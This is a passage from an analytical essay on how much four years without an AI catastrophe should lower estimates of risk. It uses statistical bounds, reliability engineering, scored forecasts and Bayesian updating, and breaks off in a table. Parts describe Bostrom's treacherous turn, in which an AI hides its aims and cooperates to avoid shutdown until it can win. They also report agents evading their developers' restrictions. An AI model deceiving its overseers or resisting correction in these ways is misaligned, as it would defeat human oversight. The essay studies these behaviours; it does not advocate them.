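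The same reasoning applies to the eruption. Suppose P is 0.5 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safer one, and Q is 0.1 in both. The chance that people exist and find no eruption in their past is 0.5 in the dangerous world and 0.9 in the safer one, a likelihood ratio of 0.56. The ratio would be the same if eruptions were harmless, so the danger of dying introduces no bias. If people instead take their existence for granted, the chances of finding no eruption are 0.91 and 0.99. The ratio is then 0.92, so a calm past is almost no evidence that the world is the safer one.

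Thomas's side has the stronger argument, because people who ignore their own survival leave out evidence. But the investor chose funds because they had survived, so he would have found clean records no matter how dangerous the business was.

The dispute makes no difference for most of the AI catastrophes at issue. An event that killed 10,000 people would leave about eight billion others to report it. Q is then practically 1, and so is the factor by which survivors underestimate the danger, so there is practically no distortion. Even a permanent loss of control could leave plenty of witnesses. The shadow could matter only for human extinction, and Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards. They note that the distant past is generally of little use for assessing dangers that people create.

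### Is the turkey a good comparison?

Taleb observes that even processes prone to disaster have histories that are mostly free of it, so a clean history does little to distinguish dangerous processes from safe ones. This does not mean that dangerous processes are common, and most things with a safe record stay safe.

To use invented figures, suppose that 1,000 technologies have each gone four years without a catastrophe, and that ten of them will later cause one. Someone who knows only that AI is among the 1,000 should put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 percent. The comparison with a turkey applies equally to all 1,000, so it doesn't change that estimate. Learning that AI has a feature ten times as common among the ten as among the rest would raise the estimate to about 9 percent.

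Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection by analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of such a plan. They argue that the idea that friendly AI models are hiding murderous aims is implausible for the same reason. The three have a stake in the matter because they run a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

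Taleb argues that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that something is safe. The cookie and gun examples both persuade because listeners already know a lot about cookies and guns. Colleagues have brought in many cookies and almost never poisoned anyone, while guns are made to kill. People have no such background knowledge about superintelligent AI. Taleb's rule is also about what to do rather than what to believe. A person can sensibly refuse a drink that has a 1 percent chance of being poisonous while thinking that it is probably fine.

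Some researchers give better reasons than the turkey example, because they name specific things that could make the future different from the past. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that some safety techniques may work only up to a certain level of ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to argue at first that their models are safe because they are not capable enough to cause serious harm. If abilities keep growing, that argument will eventually fail, and developers will need a different one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that the damage from a failure grows with a system's capability.

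Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will become powerful but reject the idea of a sudden turn. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare this with Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. During that period, people could notice and correct problems. If they are right, the turkey analogy fails, because the turkey gets no smaller warnings before it is killed. But if a capable AI hid its aims until it could win, those years might be falsely reassuring, as the farmer's meals were to the turkey.

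People also know far more about AI than the turkey knows about farming. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) reserves the term "black swan" for events that nobody could have known about. An AI catastrophe would not be one, since people have described and argued about the possibility for years. They can also study and test the models and decide whether to build the next one.

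### A checklist

These questions help distinguish a track record that is likely to mislead from one that people can rely on. The last column shows how each question applies to generative AI.

| Question | Warning sign | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the process changing? | New cases differ from those in the record in ways that affect the danger | Models are plainly changing. People dispute whether the change makes a catastrophe more likely. |
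| Could one event outweigh all the others? | Harm spreads or multiplies | An engineered epidemic or a loss of control could. People dispute how likely AI is to cause either. |
| Would growing danger be visible? | People stop finding or reporting small failures | Disputed. Developers find many faults, but nobody knows how many they miss. |
| Does anyone gain from a good record? | Those who gain also control the evidence | Companies clearly do. People dispute whether models could also behave well for show. |
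| Would witnesses survive a disaster? | The disaster would remove everyone able to report it | They would, except after human extinction. |
| Is there a specific reason to expect harm? | Evidence about causes points to harm | Disputed, and the source of much of the disagreement about the other questions. |

Marcus and Christiano, for example, could agree that models are becoming more capable and still disagree about whether there is a specific reason to expect harm.

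## How much can uneventful years and conversations prove?

Suppose that none of the warning signs in the checklist applies to generative AI. The models stay the same, people keep using them in the same way, and any catastrophe would be noticed. These conditions favour the track-record argument as much as any could. Even then, four years and billions of conversations without a catastrophe support only weak claims about the future.

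### The rule of three

Call each occasion on which a harm could occur a trial, and suppose that the harm has the same unknown chance p in every trial, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n trials without it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck of 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So

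p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound. Any larger p would have given the clean run a chance of less than 5 percent.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Even a drug that never harms the liver would get a bound of 1 in 1,000 from that trial, because the bound is the highest plausible rate given the evidence, not an estimate of the true rate.

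A count of zero also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. If the researchers would have noticed only half the cases, the 3,000 patients count as 1,500 and the bound doubles.

### Why the billions cancel

Suppose people have had 100 billion conversations with chatbots since 2022 (an invented total), and none has led to a catastrophe. The upper bound is 3 in 100 billion per conversation, which sounds extraordinarily safe. But if people have another 100 billion conversations next year, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes next year is

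100 billion × 3 / 100 billion = 3

With 1,000 past conversations and 1,000 future ones, the answer would also be 3. For n past trials and m future ones, it is 3m/n, so only the ratio of future use to past use matters.

Growth in use therefore makes the record less reassuring. If use is constant, next year will have a quarter as many conversations as the past four years combined, and the bound is 0.75. If use doubles every year, next year will have slightly more than the past four years did (16 units against 15), and the bound is 3.2. If use grows tenfold every year, the bound is 27.

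The tiny figure per conversation is somewhat useful to a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot about dinner, but society is exposed to all the conversations at once.

### Four clean years, three answers

Counting years instead of conversations avoids the large numbers. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same bound that constant use gave. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 53 percent. Christiano's forecast of 10 percent for the next year is far below that, so the four years cannot rule it out by themselves. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

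Most people want a best estimate, not an upper bound. For that they need a prior, a statement of how likely they thought each possible rate was before the record began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of the chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. After n clean years, his rule gives the chance of an event in the next year as

1 / (n + 2)

After four years that is 1/6. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and near 1, which gives

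0.5 / (n + 1)

or 1/10.

The 0.75 is higher than the other two figures because it measures something different, the worst plausible rate. The Laplace and Jeffreys figures estimate the same quantity from the same four years, so they differ only because of their priors. Laplace's prior adds one imaginary year with a catastrophe and one without, while Jeffreys' adds half a year of each. Imaginary years therefore make up a third of the evidence behind Laplace's figure and a fifth of that behind Jeffreys'.

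Both priors are odd choices for catastrophes. Anyone who applied either of them in November 2022, with no record to go on, would have put the chance of a catastrophe within a year at one half, which hardly anyone believed.

A person who started at 1 percent would get a very different answer, which would depend on how firmly she held that view. If she held it as firmly as she would after seeing one catastrophic year in 100, four years without a catastrophe would lower her estimate only to 1/104, or 0.96 percent. If she gave it only the weight of a single year of evidence, the same four years would lower her estimate to 0.01/5, or 0.2 percent.

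### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. The most often quoted safety requirement for civil airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Even that standard leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a complex program was that reliable.

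They assumed that the program fails at a constant rate and that every rate was equally likely beforehand. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would need to have already run a billion that way, which is about 114,000 years.

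Four years without an AI catastrophe would likewise give a 50 percent chance of four more such years, an 80 percent chance of one more, and a 29 percent chance of ten more. The 20 percent risk for the next year is higher than Laplace's 1/6 only because the formula treats time as continuous, while Laplace's rule counts each year as a single trial. If the trials are 48 months instead of four years, Laplace's rule gives a 19.7 percent risk for the next year.

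Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic, but an alternative that looks even more neutral gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. They also tried priors that express real confidence in a program. In their examples, 1,000 hours without a failure barely change an engineer's mind. If she concludes after the test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, she must have put that chance at 46 to 50 percent beforehand.

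In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait to see one failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough, because the common bugs appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

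Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that when testers simulate years of operation, they also have to trust the simulation and the program that marks the results. The same doubt applies when AI developers run millions of artificial attacks on a model. Britain's nuclear industry was more cautious. Its guidelines did not let plants assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more safety had to add separate protection.

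Self-driving cars brought the problem to a wider audience. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American road deaths ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

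The software researcher Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400 years "just silly", because testing need not be limited to a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the same distance in 14 years, and the 275 million miles in about five months. Jones has a point, and it applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a billion users produce evidence very quickly.

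A large fleet solves the problem for cars because they can be compared with human drivers. Human drivers kill people at a known rate per mile, and society tolerates that rate, so a bound on deaths per mile is enough to show that a new car is no worse. There is no tolerable rate of catastrophes per billion conversations. Regulators have no equivalent of the airliner standard even for ordinary failures of high-risk AI, because no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

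### What earlier evidence has to add

Before a driverless car goes on a public road, engineers have other reasons to trust it, such as simulations, design reviews and simple backup systems that can stop the car. They can rarely turn all this into a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 90 percent sure that we have met our safety goal". Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with such statements and uses the one that leads to the least reassuring conclusion.

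Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to the 275 million miles. Their imaginary company aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90 percent sure that it has succeeded. In the least reassuring case, the other 10 percent of the probability falls on cars only just more dangerous than human drivers, since test driving is slowest to expose those. To be 95 percent sure that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the company has to raise its odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If p is the human death rate per mile and g is the company's goal, n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^((p − g)n). So

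n = ln(19/9) / (p − g) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A company that was only 10 percent sure at the start would have odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. Neither company could use clean miles to show that its cars were safer than the goal, because its starting beliefs give no reason to favour any rate below the goal.

The same formula works for years of generative AI. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk of catastrophe is practically zero and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is no higher than 1 percent a year. In the least reassuring case, she needs about 75 years without a catastrophe. The four years so far have multiplied her odds by 1.04, raising her confidence from 90 to 90.4 percent. If she had started out only 10 percent sure, she would need more than 500 years.

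The example was set up to give these gloomy results, because the only risk she fears is just over 1 percent a year. If she had instead feared a risk of 50 percent a year, four years without a catastrophe would have shifted her view a lot, since the chance of that would have been only 6 percent (0.5⁴).

Her initial 90 percent would have to come from something other than the quiet years, such as evidence that safeguards work, but there is little of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well safety controls work for the most advanced AI as "severely limited" and notes that some controls have no sustained record of real-world use.

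### What counts as a trial?

A trial has to be a situation in which the catastrophe could really have happened. Ordinary use of AI in a dangerous setting can count as a trial for accidents, but a trial for misuse requires an attempt by a capable attacker.

This example uses invented figures and again starts from 100 billion conversations. If one in a million involves someone planning violence, that leaves 100,000. If one in a thousand of those involves a person who wants to kill thousands of people and has the necessary materials and skill, that leaves 100. If each plot takes ten conversations, there have been ten attempts. If all ten failed, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is 26 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent because it slightly overestimates the bound for small samples.) Two more attempts next year would then have up to a 45 percent chance of producing at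 least one catastrophe.

For loss of control, the natural unit to count is an hour in which an agent works alone and has enough ability and access to escape control if it tried. People are giving agents more work, so future hours of this kind may greatly outnumber past ones, and the bound rises with the ratio of future to past hours.

For a fault built into the model itself, each model generation should count as one trial, because all users talk to the same parameters and their conversations are not independent tests. Suppose each generation has some chance of containing a fault that would cause a catastrophe once many people used it. Billions of clean conversations are excellent evidence that past generations had no such fault, but each generation is still only one trial of whether the developers' methods produce safe models. After four safe generations, the upper bound on the chance that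 the next one has the fault is 53 percent, and another trillion conversations with the old models would not lower it.

Littlewood and Strigini make the corresponding calculation for development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 5/6 after four successes. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in an important way.

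Dependence between trials matters in conventional software too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor's safety system that an assessor is 70 percent sure has no faults. If the tests may be correlated, further tests without a failure can raise the assessor's confidence only up to a limit.

Whether AI seems to be getting safer can depend on the measure used. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising.

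Testers can learn more if they also use the failures that do occur. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next output will contain a previously unseen kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of outputs examined. If 10,000 outputs contain 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 0.2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound of this type that remains valid however often testers check it. An ordinary bound does not remain valid under repeated checking, because testers can stop when the result happens to look good. The method treats all new kinds of failure alike, though, so a harmless formatting error counts as much as an attempt to disable a monitor.

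### When models are replaced every few months

All these calculations become weaker when the system changes, and AI developers change their systems constantly. For this reason, Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue in *CENTRY* that AI risk changes over time and is not a fixed property of a system. If nothing carries over from earlier models, only the current model's record counts. For a model that has been in use for six months, Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives a one in three chance of another clean year. If everything carries over, the whole four years count, and the chance is four in five.

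Conservative Bayesian inference can handle cases in between. Zhao and colleagues imagine that a company has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed and then updates its car. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no more test miles. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the company began with strong evidence that the old version met the safety goal, but for the new version it has only the comparison with the old one. A company whose cars drove 50 million miles between updates could meet the 19 million requirement each time but not the 170 million one.

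Zhao and colleagues count a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component as a new version, and a new generation of a language model is at least as big a change. Developers would also find it hard to be 99 percent sure that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, since they release it because it can do more.

Old evidence loses much of its value after even a small change in conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) keep the car, its software and the city the same and change only the season. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, yet 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates for future work.

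One way to use a growing record safely is to let each clean period justify only a limited next step. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, calling it confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a small deployment and uses its clean record to support a short-term prediction. OpenAI's staged releases follow a similar idea. But the method works best when the same system stays in use from one stage to the next. If each stage introduces a new model, the clean record comes from a model that people no longer use.

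## What did each side expect to have happened by now?

Quiet years count mainly against people who expected trouble by now. Judging either side by the record requires checking what people predicted, in their own words, and any deadlines they gave.

A warning about an AI model can mean that the model is dangerous, that it might be dangerous, or that a later model will be. Years of wide use without serious harm would refute the first claim. They would be very weak evidence against the second, just as one dry day is very weak evidence against a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain. The third can be properly tested only with later models.

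### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses, but not mass death. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that such concerns "may grow over time". It was therefore claiming that GPT-2 might be misused and, tentatively, that later models might raise greater concern.

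The press reported this as a stronger claim. People still remember the version in the headline of Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The article's first sentence repeats the claim, and only the second gives OpenAI's actual worry, that people could misuse the software.

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, estimated that the technology would take "one or two years" to mature, after which people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, was less worried. He told the magazine that "you don't need AI to create fake news" because people can easily do it themselves.

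OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after releasing increasingly large versions. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The company still expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently.

That expectation was correct. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and in May 2021, just after Clark's two years ran out, researchers at Georgetown University reported that it could help write persuasive disinformation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent case in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Fake news and impersonation were on the 2019 list. GPT-2 itself did little known harm once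 it was public, as the critics say, but OpenAI never said that it would.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, made a bolder forecast about tools that already existed. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying of the 2024 American presidential election, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong.

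He was wrong. Tuquero (2024), reviewing the campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the expected avalanche never came. The best-known deepfake was a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for a dollar, so cost didn't prevent others from making more, but it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. IET (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no meaningful effect on that summer's British, French and European Parliament election results.

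One explanation is that people who wanted to deceive voters already had the tools to do it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's review of 78 election deepfakes also describes fakes that required no AI, including a video of an Indian opposition leader edited to remove the word "not". Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Socher had said nearly the same thing five years earlier.

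The other explanation is that the warnings worked. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. If a warning leads people to prevent the harm, it will look like a false alarm afterwards. Both explanations are probably partly true. The refusals suggest that people wanted such images, but cruder fakes succeeded, which suggests that providing the images would not have changed much.

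After the election, Etzioni conceded to GeekWire that "there wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." He warned that a large attack could still come, but this time he gave no deadline.

The volume did arrive two years later, mostly as paid advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, with total spending of just under $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project's count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. One ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave $187 million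 as the final spending figure and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

The party then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the ads did not change votes. The losses alone would not prove that, since the party might have done even worse without the ads. Still, predictions that AI fakes would decide American elections have now failed twice, the second time even though fakes were plentiful.

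### Biological attacks and cyberattacks

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two to three years there was "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" needed for a large biological attack, unless developers added safeguards. That period ended in July 2026 without any known attack of that kind. But he had forecast a risk that AI would be able to help with such an attack if developers did not add safeguards, and each part of that forecast is hard to score. Models now beat most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but the models of mid-2025 gave novices in a laboratory no significant help. Developers of closed models also added safeguards.

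Open-weight models are a better test because users can remove their safeguards. In October 2023, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and other researchers described a hackathon in which participants asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They set no date, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute their conclusion, but it does count against anyone who thought an attack would quickly follow once the information was available.

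Forecasts about hacking have been more accurate. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". It thought the more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025. That timing fits well with the large attack run with Claude Code, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The worldwide wave of hacking that some people feared has not happened, but it is harder to tell whether AI raised the total volume of attacks, because victims seldom know what the attacker used.

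### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models test them and guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's findings state only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction, although people often remember the bill as a prediction of doom.

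Opponents also predicted that the bill would stifle research, start-ups and open-source software in California, but the veto prevented anyone from finding out whether they were right. Developers have since trained models above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations without causing mass casualties. This is evidence against the view that models of that size would be immediately disastrous, but it doesn't show that testing them was pointless.

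Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's debate, lists earlier and stricter proposals. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a limit that Llama 2 exceeded. Other groups wanted bans or strict rules at 10²⁵. According to the review, all these proposals "claimed that past thresholds would bring DOOM".

That treats a proposed rule as a forecast, which is usually a mistake. Suppose a ban would cost $10 billion and prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Someone who cared only about expected costs would support the ban if the chance of the catastrophe were above 0.1 percent, so they could support it even if they thought the model was almost certainly harmless. The critics are right, though, that a ban costs something whether or not the model was dangerous. A movement that proposes ten such bans should tell the public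 roughly how many it expects to prove unnecessary.

### Forecasts of calm

Reassuring forecasts should be checked in the same way. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains the obvious fact that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

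Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and four years after that it had a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Marcus's complaint that the systems were unreliable has held up better than the claim in his title. He has also made a rarer kind of forecast, one that judges can settle. At the end of 2024, he bet Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing prize-winning books.

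The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that AI would be "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He said it was superstition to think AI would develop motives of its own and try to kill everyone. No AI has tried to kill everyone, but agents have since worked around their developers' restrictions, so "controlled" was too strong.

Scored on their wording, the forecasts come out like this:

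| Forecast | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2019: people could use text models for disinformation | 2021 | Right |
| Socher, 2019: fake news doesn't need AI | None | Right about 2024 |
| LeCun, 2022: text alone will never teach a model about the table | None | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong about progress |
| Amodei, 2023: substantial risk that AI supplies what bioweapon makers lack | July 2026 | Unsettled |
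| Andreessen, 2023: people will control AI | None | Too strong |
| Etzioni, 2023: a tsunami of misinformation | November 2024 | Wrong |
| British cyber agency, 2024: more and worse cyberattacks | January 2026 | Probably right |

This sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show which side forecasts better. Confident statements did badly on both sides, and cautious ones held up partly because they are hard to refute. None of the warnings in the table predicted a catastrophe by 2026, and most of the gloomiest forecasts have later deadlines or none. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043.

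### Crying wolf

Critics still see a pattern. Techdirt quotes Rohit Krishnan's remark that the proposed danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". He implies that if crossing each line turns out to be harmless, people should stop listening to those who draw the next one.

Scott Alexander answers this charge in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and warns him again before he takes 250 mg and 500 mg, but he is fine each time. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to be careful at each step because every drug is toxic at some dose. The warnings meant "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now", which was never a failed prediction.

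Alexander limits the reply to quantities that keep rising. His counterexample is an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time or certain in the end, so she should lose credibility as her predictions fail, quickly if she claims 98 percent certainty and slowly if she claims 2 percent. He places AI with the drug. (He gives SB 1047's threshold as 10²⁵ operations, but the bill that Newsom vetoed set it ten times higher.)

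In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disputes the broader claim that past panics, such as those on Mueller's list, discredit current fears about AI. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so a list of false alarms is useful only alongside a count of the dangers people ignored, and nobody has made an unbiased count of both.

### When should a warner concede?

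The reply about the drug is sound, but people who warn of catastrophe could use it to defend their view indefinitely. They should concede some ground in at least three situations.

The simplest is a missed deadline. Etzioni named an election, the election passed, and he admitted his mistake.

Repeated safe outcomes can also be evidence against a warning expressed as a probability. Suppose a doctor had put the chance of death at 20 percent for each of ten doses. The patient would have had only an 11 percent chance of surviving them all (0.8¹⁰), so his survival would be good reason to think that the doctor exaggerates. At 2 percent a dose, the chance of survival would have been 82 percent, and his survival would be little reason to doubt the doctor. People who call for caution each time models get larger seldom give such figures, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the lack of a catastrophe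 so far suggests that they exaggerate the risk.

In the third situation, which is the most relevant to AI, the feared ability arrives but the feared result does not follow. Alexander writes that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists commit attacks. AI can already hack important systems, and terrorists have already used it to help commit attacks, but the harm so far has fallen well short of catastrophe. AI has therefore passed a level of ability that Alexander himself used to illustrate danger. Someone who warns of catastrophe can answer that the help was still weak, or that few capable people have tried, but has to make that case specifically and describe what stronger help would look like.

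The comparison with a drug also overlooks that defences can improve. Banks patch their software and laboratories can start checking orders for DNA, whereas a patient's liver doesn't get stronger between doses. The chance of harm depends on AI's abilities relative to those defences, and that gap could widen, shrink or stay the same as the abilities grow. There may therefore be no level of ability at which misuse becomes catastrophic. The comparison works better for loss of control, if the defences consist of people supervising systems that come to outthink them.

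### Bostrom's quiet decades

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted a period without catastrophe. In his scenario, AI systems spread over years and decades into cars, factories and armies. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace these mishaps to errors of judgement by the AI. Smarter systems then make fewer mistakes. Few people listen to warnings of catastrophe, because it seems from experience that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Finally, developers build a much more capable system and release it after it behaves perfectly in a closed test.

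Bostrom argued that an AI with aims its makers would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Such a system behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, until it is strong enough to win and no longer has that reason to cooperate. It then behaves far worse, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

Bostrom wrote this eight years before ChatGPT, so he wasn't making an excuse for a disaster that had failed to arrive. That counts for something, but the years without a disaster still aren't evidence for his theory, because people who expect AI to remain safe predicted them too. Similarly, tomorrow's sunrise won't support a preacher's claim that the sun will rise every morning until the world ends, because astronomers also expect it to rise.

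The calm neither supports nor refutes the theory, so the theory is hard to test on this evidence. But it also requires that an AI can tell a test from real use, that it can pursue an aim while hiding it, and that training can leave it with an aim its developers did not choose. Experimenters can look for each of these in models too weak to do much damage.

The record since 2022 also differs from Bostrom's story, in which early mishaps are unintentional errors that become rarer as the systems improve. OpenAI's long-running model evaded restrictions that its less capable predecessors had stayed within, and it did so clumsily enough for people to notice. This is some evidence that disaster would not approach as smoothly and silently as he described, but it gives little reason to think that more capable models are safer.

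## How far should a quiet record shift belief?

How much four years without a catastrophe should reduce someone's fear depends on which theory of danger she held. Those years are hardly evidence against Bostrom's theory, which predicted them. Other theories made such a quiet period much less likely, so people who held them have more reason to change their minds.

An example with three risk models makes this precise. A risk model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, specific enough that we can infer from it what people should see beforehand. All the figures are invented.

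### Three models, one record

In November 2022 a woman considers three possibilities. Under steady danger, generative AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in every year of wide use. Under threshold danger, AI is almost harmless until it passes some level of ability that no model will reach before 2027, and very dangerous after that. Under little danger, a catastrophe is very unlikely at any level of ability. She gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so she thinks AI is as likely to be dangerous as not.

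If steady danger is true, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. She puts the chance at 0.99 under threshold danger and 0.995 under little danger. To apply Bayes' rule to the three models, she multiplies her belief in each model by the probability of the record under that model, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that her new beliefs add up to 1.

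| Model | Belief in 2022 | Probability of four quiet years | Product | Belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady danger | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.09 |
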